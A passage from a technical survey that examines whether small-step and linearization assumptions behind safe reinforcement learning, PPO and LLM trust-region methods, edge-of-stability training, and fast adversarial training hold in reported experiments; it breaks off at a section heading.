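Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and trained SB-TRPO and ten baselines for 20 million steps. They report the share of episodes without any violation. The table shows the share with at least one, calculated from their figures.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper velocity | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Swimmer velocity | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Car circle | 1% | 3% | 1% |
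| Point push | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Car push | 7% | 12% | 29% |
| Point goal | 14% | 12% | 32% |
| Car goal | 18% | 11% | 34% |

CPO and C-TRPO look safer than SB-TRPO on most of the difficult tasks in the lower half of the table, but their average reward there was negative. On Car goal, for example, they tended to avoid the area where the goals were. SB-TRPO earned positive reward on all seven tasks, but with more violations. No method came close to perfect safety on the four hardest tasks.

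These results provide little evidence about CPO's theorem. With a limit of zero, any violation puts a policy over the limit, so CPO often uses its recovery step, which the theorem does not cover. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the direction that raises reward fastest. For CPO and C-TRPO, the angle was mostly around 90 degrees or more, a sign that both spent much of their training in recovery.

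### Separating linearization from estimation

A cost prediction can fail because the step was too long or because the estimates behind it were wrong. In principle, varying the trust-region size δ could distinguish these causes. Step length scales with √δ, so making δ a hundred times smaller makes the step about ten times shorter. For small steps, errors from curvature scale with the square of the step length, so they should shrink about a hundredfold. This applies to the error in the linear approximation of the cost and, typically, to the error from using the old policy's states. The error from a wrong slope estimate is proportional to step length, so it would shrink only tenfold. Noise in the measurement of the current cost would not shrink at all.

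The published sweeps vary other settings. Wagner and colleagues varied the share of the possible cost reduction that each update must achieve, and Milosevic and colleagues varied the barrier weight and the recovery threshold. The best evidence on causes therefore comes from three narrower experiments.

The most direct test of linearization is in the appendix of the SB-TRPO paper. Wagner and colleagues compared the changes predicted by the linear and quadratic formulas with values recomputed for the new policy. The linear formula predicted the cost reduction accurately but underestimated the gain in reward. The quadratic formula overestimated the KL divergence, so the real steps were shorter than the limit allowed. At δ = 0.01, the approximation errors were mostly conservative.

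The comparison used the same batch of data on both sides, so noise and critic errors could not affect it. For the same reason, it does not show whether the predicted cost matched the new policy's true cost. The robot on the ledge would pass this test even though its true cost was far over the limit, because its predicted cost involved no linearization in the weights. To measure this remaining error, researchers could run each new policy for enough episodes to average out the noise and compare its cost with the prediction. In a simulator, this would take only computing time.

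To isolate the effect of noise, Milosevic and colleagues added random errors of different sizes to C-TRPO's estimates of future cost on the ant velocity task and left the algorithm otherwise unchanged. The regret rose with the size of the errors. Bad estimates can therefore cause violations at a fixed trust-region size, although the experiment does not show how bad the estimates are in normal training.

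A rough calculation suggests that sampling noise can add substantially to measured regret. A batch of 20,000 steps, as in the SB-TRPO experiments, contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40, the batch average has a standard error of about 9. A policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit of 25 would then add about 3.6 to the regret per update on average, because regret counts only the batches above the limit. Over 500 updates, the regret would reach about 1,800 without any real violation. For comparison, CPO and C-TRPO had regrets between 1,466 and 2,701 on Racecar circle, Point goal and Point push.

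The third experiment concerns the critic, a network that predicts future rewards and costs. Its predictions reduce noise but can be systematically wrong. Wagner and colleagues trained SB-TRPO with critics and also with plain sums of the observed rewards and costs, keeping the trust region the same:

| Task | Episodes with a violation, observed sums | With critics | With critics and a stricter safety setting |
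|---|---|---|---|
| Car goal | 34% | 60% | 38% |
| Point goal | 32% | 49% | 31% |
| Car circle | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Swimmer velocity | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The sums are noisier than the critic's estimates, yet they gave fewer violations on three of the four tasks. This suggests that bias in the critic's estimates contributed to the violations, but it is not conclusive, because the critics also changed the reward estimates. On those three tasks, the policies trained with critics earned more reward and had more violations. The stricter setting, which required 80% of the possible cost reduction per update instead of 75%, removed most of the difference.

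Together, these experiments suggest that estimation error is the more likely cause at the usual trust-region size. Wagner and colleagues take a similar view, and say that sparse costs and noisy gradients are likely reasons why every method falls short on the hard tasks. In those tasks, a near miss has zero cost, so the data give no sign of danger before the first contact. Shorter steps would not fix a related problem that Ray and colleagues describe, that algorithms learning only from fresh experience must keep having accidents to learn from them.

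### What an average cost hides

Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that is unsafe on all 1,000 steps of one episode in 40 and safe in the others meets a limit of 25. A batch of 30 episodes, the size Ray and colleagues used for Point and Car, would have a 47% chance of containing no unsafe episode, in which case the measured cost would be zero.

A low average cost doesn't show how violations are distributed across episodes. In the zero-limit tests, CPO's average cost on Point goal was 9.3, far below the usual limit of 25. But 86% of its episodes had no cost at all, so the rest must have averaged about 66. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15, the share of violation-free episodes on Swimmer velocity fell from 99% to 0.1% for CPO and from 97% to 0.9% for C-TRPO. Nearly every episode can contain a few violations without pushing the average above 15.

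The final results in these tests cover the last 50 episodes of each of five runs, which is too few to rule out rare accidents. If none of the 250 episodes contains a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. The costs also reflect little about severity. In Safety Gym, a step on which the robot brushes against a vase is assigned the same cost as one on which it drives into a moving object at full speed.

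## Measurements of how far policy updates really move

Logs of the probability ratios and the KL divergence show how far each update moved the policy, which benchmark scores don't show. Most such measurements are of PPO, which replaces TRPO's explicit limit on the KL divergence with a simpler rule.

### What PPO's clip does

For each action in a batch, PPO computes the ratio r of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It also estimates the advantage A, here for reward instead of cost, so a positive value is good. The program then maximizes the average of

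min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A),

where "clip" replaces r with the nearest value in the stated range and c is typically 0.2. If A is positive and r is above 1.2, or A is negative and r is below 0.8, the action contributes nothing to the gradient. Otherwise it contributes exactly what it would without clipping.

Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move the policy further, but sets no hard limit on how far it moves. At the first step on a new batch, the new and old policies are identical, so every probability ratio equals 1 and the gradient is the same as for the unclipped objective. The size of that step depends only on the optimizer and the gradient.

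Suppose the driving policy that brakes at a yellow light with probability 0.9 has a single weight θ, with a braking probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The batch contains one action, driving on, with an advantage of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the probability of driving on from 0.1 to 0.108, a ratio of 1.08. At a learning rate of 1, it raises the probability to 0.215, a ratio of 2.15. The gradient is then zero, so the policy stays well outside the limit. In a neural network, the ratio can move even further because updates for other actions change the same weights.

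The ratio is also a noisy measure of distance, as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) argues. In any situation, the total variation between the policies is half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions, but PPO checks the ratio for one sampled action at a time. If the braking probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a sample where the car braked has a ratio of 0.89, which is within the limit, and a sample where it drove on has a ratio of 2, which is outside it. Because the old policy brakes 90% of the time, the same policy change is within the limit for about nine samples in ten.

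### Simulated robots in 2020

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine features in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They tested four of these in every combination on two simulated walking robots. Reward scaling, the choice of initial weights and the falling learning rate were all necessary for the highest rewards, but the fourth feature was not.

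They then logged the size of the updates on a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios consistently exceeded the clip limit, both in standard PPO and in a stripped-down version without the extra features. The mean KL divergence nevertheless stayed low compared with the 0.07 limit they used for TRPO. It tended to rise during training in the stripped-down version, but in the standard one it peaked halfway through and then fell. Both versions used the same clipping rule, so the rule cannot explain the difference.

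To find out how much the clip contributed to reward, Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without it:

| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard code | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, core algorithm only | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping, with extra features | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

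Each figure is an average reward over at least 80 trained policies. The extra features affected reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did. On all three tasks, PPO with the extra features but no clip earned more reward than the core algorithm, which has the clip but not the extra features.

The low KL divergence is good evidence that well-tuned PPO takes moderate steps on average. But the researchers had tuned the learning rates for the best reward, so these runs do not show what happens at a badly chosen one. A low mean also does not rule out a large change in a rare state, like the one that made the robot fall off the ledge.

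### Why the bound grows with the square of the length

When a language model writes a response, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The program usually gives one reward at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rewards are not discounted, so the number of tokens T plays the role of 1/(1 − γ) in the bounds for robots.

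Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work through the consequences. Let v be the largest total variation between the old and new policies at any token. At position t, the same two factors as in the bounds for robots limit the error of the surrogate:

1. The new policy's choice of token changes the expected reward by at most 2v.
2. Each earlier token may have shifted the distribution of the text so far by v, so the total shift is at most (t − 1)v.

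The error at position t is at most twice the product of these two numbers, which is 4(t − 1)v². Summing this bound over all T positions gives 2T(T − 1)v². By Pinsker's inequality, v² is at most half the largest per-token KL divergence δ, so the total error is at most T(T − 1)δ.

For a response of 4,096 tokens and δ = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001, or about 1,677, while the reward is between 0 and 1. For a response of 100 tokens, the same δ gives a bound of 0.99. To reduce the bound to 1 at 4,096 tokens, δ would have to be about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

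Li and colleagues derive several tighter bounds for the same length:

| What the bound uses | Error bound |
|---|---|
| Per-token KL of at most 10⁻⁴ | 1,677 |
| The same, with a shift in earlier text that grows with √t instead of t | 35.0 |
| The same per-token limit, and a KL of 0.01 over the whole response | 8.2 |
| Per-token total variation of at most 0.005, and 0.05 over the whole response | 4.1 |

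The last two bounds assume that most tokens barely change. A KL divergence of 0.01 over 4,096 tokens is an average of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per token, about a fortieth of the permitted maximum. If every token reached that maximum, the whole-response divergence would be 0.41 and the best KL-based bound would be 35.

The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the predicted gain exceeds the error bound. The reward cannot rise by more than 1, so a bound of 4.1 gives no guarantee for any realistic prediction, although Li and colleagues call their guarantee non-vacuous. The bound is 4T·v·D, where D is the total variation over whole responses. With v still at 0.005, it falls below 1 when D is below about 0.012, and two policies that close can differ on as few as one response in 82.

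Their experiments used much looser thresholds, 0.05 for the largest per-token KL divergence in one version and 0.001 for the average in another. Even if every possible response met the 0.05 limit, their best general formula would give a bound of about 2,600 at 4,096 tokens. For the average, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful bound, which is four times the expected sum of the per-token total variations. It therefore grows only in proportion to length and doesn't require a limit on the worst token. With an average KL divergence of 0.001, this bound is at most about 370 at the same length. For it to fall to 1, the average total variation per token would have to fall to about 0.00006.

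### Two programs that should agree

In the robot experiments, the old and new policies are identical before the first update, but in language-model training they often differ because one program generates the text and another computes the gradients. Li and colleagues describe three causes of the difference.

- **Rounding.** The two programs add numbers in different orders and often store them at different precisions. Order alone can matter: in ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit.
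- **Expert routing.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. If two subnetworks have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model uses, and the token's probability can jump.
- **Stale weights.** To save time, the generating program may still be running an earlier version of the model while training continues.

A smaller learning rate does not remove the first two differences, because they exist even when the weights are identical. PPO's clip can also fail to limit their effect. Suppose a routing change gives a token a probability of 0.001 in the generating program and 0.9 in the training program, a ratio of 900. (Li and colleagues' example mistakenly reverses these probabilities.) A bad response has a negative advantage, and PPO does not clip large ratios when the advantage is negative. The token therefore enters the gradient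 with a weight of 900.

Qi and colleagues compared the two programs on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open mixture-of-experts model, with identical weights. The ratios varied widely for improbable tokens, while the total variation was more stable. Improbable tokens are common enough to matter. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled in a measurement on the same model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

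Qi and colleagues tested whether this mismatch can ruin a training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should eventually get it to solve them all. Without a trust region, the mismatch grew until performance collapsed, even though learning rates in this field are around one millionth.

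Trust regions also failed when measured from the wrong starting point. Many open-source training programs recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software and clip relative to those. The ratios then start at exactly 1, which hides the difference between the recomputed probabilities and those of the program that generated the text. Runs with this design collapsed, and changing only the reference point made a stable run collapse too.

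They also looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent collapse. Training did not collapse when they blocked updates on badly rewarded responses where the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent collapse. This experiment is better evidence about cause than a comparison of final scores, because it changes only one small class of updates. It also shows that an average step size can reveal little about collapse, since at least 99.5% of updates did not need blocking.

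### Discarding whole responses

Li and colleagues' method, trust region masking, applies the limit to entire responses. It stores the generating model's probabilities for all possible tokens and compares them with the training model's. If the KL divergence at any token exceeds the threshold, the whole response contributes nothing to the update. A variant compares the threshold with the average divergence over the response instead.

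This filter does not make the theorem's requirement hold, which is that every text the model could produce stays within the limit. If the filter removes a response, the requirement has already failed, and discarding the response does not change either policy. Li and colleagues explain this and present the filter as a way to test the requirement and avoid destructive gradients. They recommend an acceptance rate above 70% as a diagnostic, but a single rejection disproves the requirement because the program computes the divergence exactly.

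They also prove a guarantee that allows rejections. It subtracts the rejection rate from the guaranteed gain, so rejecting 30% of responses lowers the gain by 0.3 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. The guarantee also subtracts the total variation over whole responses and an error term for the accepted ones. In the version that needs no further assumption, this error term can grow exponentially with response length.

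The filter also accepts short responses more often than long ones. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter accepts 95% of 500-token responses but only 66% of 4,096-token responses. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length.

The tests of the method used Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, and mathematics problems with checkable answers. The baseline was GRPO, a relative of PPO that estimates advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. Training was less stable with clipping of individual tokens than with no clipping. Masking kept training stable with a threshold of 0.05 on the maximum or 0.001 on the average. Looser thresholds of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average failed separately but worked together.

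The experiment supports masking as an engineering method, at least for this model and task. It is weaker evidence about the theorem, because its measure of mismatch averages the difference in log-probability over each response before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative differences can cancel. A response could score zero and still contain the large token-level divergences that the theorem is about.

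### Other ways to limit the step

Several methods from 2026 change what the program measures or what it does when an update reaches the limit. Qi and colleagues use two tokens to show that the probability ratio can be a poor measure of how far a policy moves. The first token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. A clip of 0.2 allows this because the ratio is 0.808, but the change has a KL divergence of at least 0.18, about 1,800 times the per-token value in the 1,677 calculation. The second token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. PPO blocks any further increase because the ratio is 100, although the change moves only about 1% of the probability.

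Their algorithm, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability instead. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ratio but calculates a different range for each token, based on how far that token's probability could move if the whole distribution stayed within a given KL divergence of the old one. The table shows where each rule stops pushing a token's probability further.

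| Rule and setting | A token at 0.99 can fall to | A token at 0.08 can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, clip of 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.096 |
| DPPO, change of 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| BandPO, KL divergence of 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

Both new rules are stricter than PPO for the likely token and looser for the unlikely one. A step can still overshoot the limit that either one sets. In their simplest forms, both measure change only at the sampled token. If that token stays at 0.3 while two others swap probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.5, but the measured change is zero. A version of DPPO that tracks the 20 most likely tokens would detect this change, though it performed about the same in Qi and colleagues' tests.

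Yao and colleagues replace the cut-off with a smooth penalty. As a token's probability moves away from its old value, the token's weight in the gradient shrinks, reaches zero at the limit and then turns negative, which pushes the policy back. PPO and DPPO do not push it back this way. The size of the limit in the experiments is unclear. Yao and colleagues give a "regularization threshold" of 12.5, but a probability cannot change by more than 1. If 12.5 is the limit, the weight stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and never turns negative. The limit would be 0.04 if 12.5 is instead the coefficient of the penalty.

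Even with a good measure of distance, the program has to predict whether an update will increase it. PPO and DPPO treat an update as increasing the distance if it moves the sampled token further from its old probability. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be wrong. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and now have 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08. Raising the second token moves it further from 0.1, but it also takes probability from the first token, which is well above its old value. The overall divergence falls, so the PPO and DPPO rule would block a helpful update.

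Their replacement calculates the slope of the divergence along the update. This is another linearization. Zhou and colleagues state that the sign is reliable only if the step is short enough for the slope to dominate the curvature, and that updates for other tokens can change the result.

Position matters as well, since an early token influences everything after it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter limits for early tokens and caps the average divergence of the text so far. In their comparison, the cap multiplies the error bound by the ratio of the average limit to the per-token limit. An average limit one tenth of the per-token limit would reduce the bound from 1,677 to about 168, but the bound would still include the factor T(T − 1).

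All of these papers report better training results than their baselines, mostly measured by accuracy on competition mathematics. The BandPO experiments also compare different trust-region sizes, which is rare. At KL limits of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, average accuracy was 20.4%, 22.0% and 20.3% on a 3-billion-parameter model, and 50.1%, 51.4% and 50.6% on a 7-billion-parameter model. The middle limit gave the highest accuracy on both models, but accuracy does not measure how well the surrogate predicted the effect of each update.

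Evidence is mixed on whether every run needs a trust region. Yao and colleagues found that training without one did well in some of their six settings but lost accuracy in three. With a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 25% to 17%. Ratio-based limits often failed in settings with low numerical precision, where the two programs disagree more.

None of the successful settings is close to the range where the theorems give a useful guarantee. For 4,096 tokens, Li and colleagues' formulas give an error bound of about 2,500 for DPPO's limit of 0.15, even if that limit applied to the full distribution at every token. BandPO's limit of 0.05 gives about 2,600. The trust region helps in these runs by preventing certain destructive updates, and the evidence for this is experimental.

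### Reward is not the same as safety

The theorems in these papers guarantee that expected reward will rise. In most of the experiments, the reward is 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. An update could meet every condition of such a theorem and still make the model more likely to give dangerous advice, because the reward does not measure that.

Qi and colleagues also trained two models on scores from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. For one, they used prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPPO raised the scores faster than GRPO. Whether that made the responses safer depends on how well the reward model detects harm, and limiting step size cannot improve that detection.

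The total variation over whole responses gives a more direct safety guarantee, which doesn't depend on the reward. If it is at most 0.05, no type of response can become more than 5 percentage points more likely in one update. In the example with the error bound of 4.1, this alone guarantees that the reward cannot fall by more than 0.05. The guarantee is still weak for rare harms, since it would allow the rate of dangerous responses to rise from 0.01% to 5%. Over twenty such updates, the permitted changes add up to 100 percentage points.

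Training programs that store all the token probabilities can estimate this limit by adding up the KL divergences along each response, averaging over many responses and applying Pinsker's inequality. A whole-response KL divergence of 0.01 limits the change in any outcome's probability to about 7 percentage points. At the masking experiment's average threshold of 0.001 per token, a 4,096-token response can reach a divergence of 4.1, where the inequality gives a limit above 100%.

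## Training experiments that test the small-step and linear assumptions

The KL divergence measures how far an update moves a policy, but whether the step was short enough for the slope to predict its effect depends on curvature. Two groups of experiments, mostly on image classifiers, measured how curved the loss becomes during training. In one group, training succeeded even though the usual step-size condition failed, while in the other, a linear approximation failed and the network lost its resistance to attack.

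### Sharpness rises to the limit

Cohen and colleagues tested whether real training keeps the learning rate η below 2/sharpness, as the descent lemma requires. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set and so avoids sampling noise. They trained one of their networks, which had two hidden layers, to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

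At a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training but stayed below the threshold of 600. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200, and the sharpness reached it. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. The run would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but here the loss soon began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and also found it in convolutional networks and a small transformer.

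They also traced the gradient-flow path with an accurate Runge–Kutta method. Many networks followed that path closely until its sharpness reached 2/η and left it shortly afterwards. The transformer did not follow it closely even before then.

For VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness along the flow rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay below the threshold throughout. At a learning rate of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps. The threshold at that rate is 12.5, so the faster run took place in much flatter regions than the flow passes through.

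The step size limits the sharpness. When the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300. They also tried resetting the learning rate to 1/sharpness at every step, which makes the loss fall each time. This rule did much worse than a fixed rate of 1/(initial sharpness), even though the fixed rate often raised the loss.

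Sharpening is weaker in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that it happens only if the sharpness starts below the level where it would settle. Other optimizers have different thresholds, and *The Road Taken* (2026) finds systematic deviations from the simple formulas for those thresholds. When training uses small random batches, as it usually does, the sharpness may not settle at a predictable level. But Cohen and colleagues found that these runs also reach a state where some steps raise the expected loss and shorter ones would consistently lower it.

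### Self-stabilization

*Self-Stabilization* (2022) gave the standard explanation for why these runs don't diverge. Let S be the sharpness and r the size of the swing to either side of a slowly moving centre.

1. While S is below 2/η, ordinary training tends to raise it.
2. Once S is above 2/η, each step along the steepest direction overshoots the centre by more than the last, so the weights jump from side to side and r grows.
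3. Over two steps the jumps nearly cancel, and the centre moves by the average of the gradients at the two ends. That average is about ∇L + (r²/2)∇S, so the centre descends the loss plus a penalty on sharpness.
4. The penalty grows with r² until it outweighs the sharpening. S falls below 2/η, the swings shrink, and the cycle can start again.

The extra term comes from the third derivative of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out.

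Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, use the loss e^(−x)·y² to illustrate one such cycle. Its curvature in the y direction is 2e^(−x), so moving to larger x makes the loss flatter. At η = 1.5 the threshold is 1.33. A run from x = 0 and y = 0.1 goes as follows:

| Step | x | y | Curvature in y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.010 |
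| 1 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 1.97 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.29 | −0.70 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.33 | −0.26 | 0.53 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 1.36 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.0008 |

Under gradient descent, the loss rises 37-fold and then falls almost to zero. Gradient flow from the same start keeps x + y²/4 constant, so it ends at x = 0.0025, where the curvature is still about 2. If safety required x to stay below 1, gradient flow would be safe and gradient descent would not, although both drive the loss toward zero.

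### Continuous models that allow large steps

Gradient flow has no learning rate, so it cannot describe any of this. Several newer models are designed to account for the step size while remaining easy to analyze with calculus.

Central Flow, from *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), averages out the oscillations in training. It follows gradient flow on the loss but keeps to weights whose sharpness is at most 2/η. In experiments it predicted the averaged path of many networks well. It takes so much computation that it is limited to small networks and datasets, and it becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. It also tends to be less accurate for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than for squared error, and it may fail for networks with ReLU activations.

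Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and track its midpoint and extent. Their equations take less compute than Central Flow and are about as accurate on typical networks. They prove that the model gives the correct sharpness threshold of 2/η for a quadratic loss, but they designed it for the steady phase after the first large spikes. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, tracks the midpoint, the direction of the swing and its size separately. The size grows at the rate S − 2/η, where S is the sharpness, so it shrinks when S is below the threshold. This model also reproduces the first spikes. It must start with a small swing, which represents rounding errors and similar disturbances. If the initial swing is zero, the model reduces to gradient flow and nothing stops the sharpening.

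Berthier's *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (September 2026) derives Central Flow by assuming that the loss is a steep valley plus ε times a gentle slope along its floor. With ε = 0.0001, the weights jump across the valley at every step, a cycle of self-stabilization takes on the order of 100 steps, and the drift along the floor on the order of 10,000. Central Flow emerges as ε goes to zero. Berthier presents the result as a well-supported conjecture, not a theorem, and notes that artificial examples can break one of its assumptions.

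None of these derivations supplies a general bound on the distance between the model and the actual weights, so a proof that the model stays in a safe set does not yet apply to the training run. Central Flow also describes an average, which can stay inside a limit while every second step crosses it. Edge Flow predicts the size of the oscillation, and therefore the margin a designer would need.

### Convergence proofs for large steps

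Rigorous results exist for simpler models. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) studies a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate. The descent lemma covers learning rates η below 8 there. Above that, the loss may oscillate at first but eventually falls steadily. A 2024 proof by other researchers limited the oscillating phase to a number of steps proportional to η. Gong and Li's limit is C·(ln η)^p, where C and p depend on the data.

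This is a huge improvement for large enough η, but the constants determine how large η must be. For 100 examples that span at least four dimensions with a margin of 0.5 (the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, when no example is longer than 1), Gong and Li's formulas give p = 17 and C of about 730,000. The new limit is then lower than the old one only for learning rates above roughly 10³⁶. Gong and Li acknowledge that their bounds are not tight. The theorem also gives no bound on how high the loss may climb before it settles, and a proof of safety during training would need one.

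Tarmoun and colleagues prove convergence rates for the weights themselves, and self-stabilization appears in the proof. Their framework covers logistic and cross-entropy losses under five assumptions, which they verify for linear classifiers on symmetric, separable data. They also find that large steps can leave the classifier pointing away from the direction with the widest margin after any finite number of steps.

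Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, studies a case in which the sharpness stays close to the threshold to the end. The example loss 5x² diverges at η = 0.21. Subtracting x⁴/4 makes the curvature decline away from the minimum, and gradient descent from x = 1 then settles into jumping between about 0.69 and −0.69 without reaching the minimum. Gan proves that replacing x with a product of two parameters can make gradient descent converge instead. The weights move along a curve of equally good minima to one whose sharpness is just under 2/η. The theorem is limited to two parameters and requires a small enough learning rate and a start near a minimum that is only slightly too sharp. It applies to binary cross-entropy but not to a pure quadratic.

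A safety proof that assumes the step size η stays below 2/sharpness throughout training will therefore seldom apply to full-batch training of standard networks at practical speeds. In the VGG example, meeting the assumption requires at least 50 times as many steps. Violating it is mostly harmless to the final training loss, but it undermines a proof that the loss never rises or that the weights stay near the gradient flow. The experiments also provide no direct evidence about the curvature of a separate safety measure, such as the one in the theorem of Mestres and colleagues.

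### An attack that is exact on a linear loss

Adversarial training tries to make a classifier resist small, deliberate changes to its input. For each image x, an attacker may add a change δ that alters every colour value by at most ε. Training should minimize the loss under the worst such change, which requires solving a maximization problem for every image at every training step.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves it with a single step in the space of images. If the loss is linear within the permitted range, the change adds g·δ to it, where g is the gradient with respect to the image. Each colour value contributes gᵢδᵢ separately, and the largest contribution comes from moving as far as allowed in the direction of the slope:

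δ = ε·sign(g).

If the loss is linear, the strongest attack within the limits changes every colour value by the maximum allowed, in whichever direction raises the loss. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8 on the colour scale of 0 to 255. That is barely visible, but an image has 3,072 colour values, so the whole change has a length of about 1.7 when the scale is reduced to 0 to 1. If the loss has curvature λ along that change, linearization leaves about 1.5λ out of its estimate of the loss.

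FGSM can fail when the loss is curved. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 4t(1 − t), where t = 1 is the largest permitted change. The slope at t = 0 is positive, so FGSM goes to t = 1, where the loss is zero, and misses the peak of 1 at t = ½. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack takes several smaller steps and recomputes the slope after each, so it can find such peaks, but it makes training several times slower.

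### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that single-step training could nearly match PGD training if the attack started from a random point in the permitted range. With the same speed-ups, PGD training reached 50.7% accuracy under a strong 50-step attack in 69 minutes, while their best single-step version reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, an exact verifier proved 96.8% of images safe after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, with changes limited to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1.

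Some versions failed completely, though. Accuracy under the multi-step attack suddenly dropped to zero during training, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. They suggested that single-step training needs varied attacks that fill the whole permitted range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, offered a different explanation, that the random start merely shortens the average change and so makes the linear approximation better. The last column of this table applies their formula to the settings that Wong and colleagues tested:

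| Starting point | Attack step | Accuracy under multi-step attack | Typical change per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 | 0.0% | 8.0 |
| Random | 8 | 44.0% | 6.5 |
| Random | 10 | 46.1% | 7.1 |
| Random | 16 | 0.0% | 8.0 |

Both failures occurred with the full step of 8. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then removed the randomness and cut the step to 7. With early stopping in every case, accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with a random start and 36.4% with the full step. They also restricted PGD to the corners of the permitted range, which removes variety but keeps multiple steps, and its accuracy stayed at about 50%. These two experiments are strong evidence that the accuracy of the approximation matters more than variety.

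The experiments measured linearity directly by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine between the two gradients is 1 for a linear loss. Around epoch 23 of one run (an epoch is one pass through the data), the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy against PGD attacks fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy against FGSM attacks rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. In a tiny network with four filters, a single filter that amplified noise caused the collapse. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

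The proposed remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when nearby gradients point in different directions. It prevented the collapse at attack limits up to 32 and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Shortening the attack takes less compute, but random starts with a step of 1.25 times the limit worked only up to a limit of 9 and failed at 10. The explanation also has an exception on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where the random-start version collapsed at a limit of 6 and plain FGSM did not, though the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

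### Why training doesn't recover

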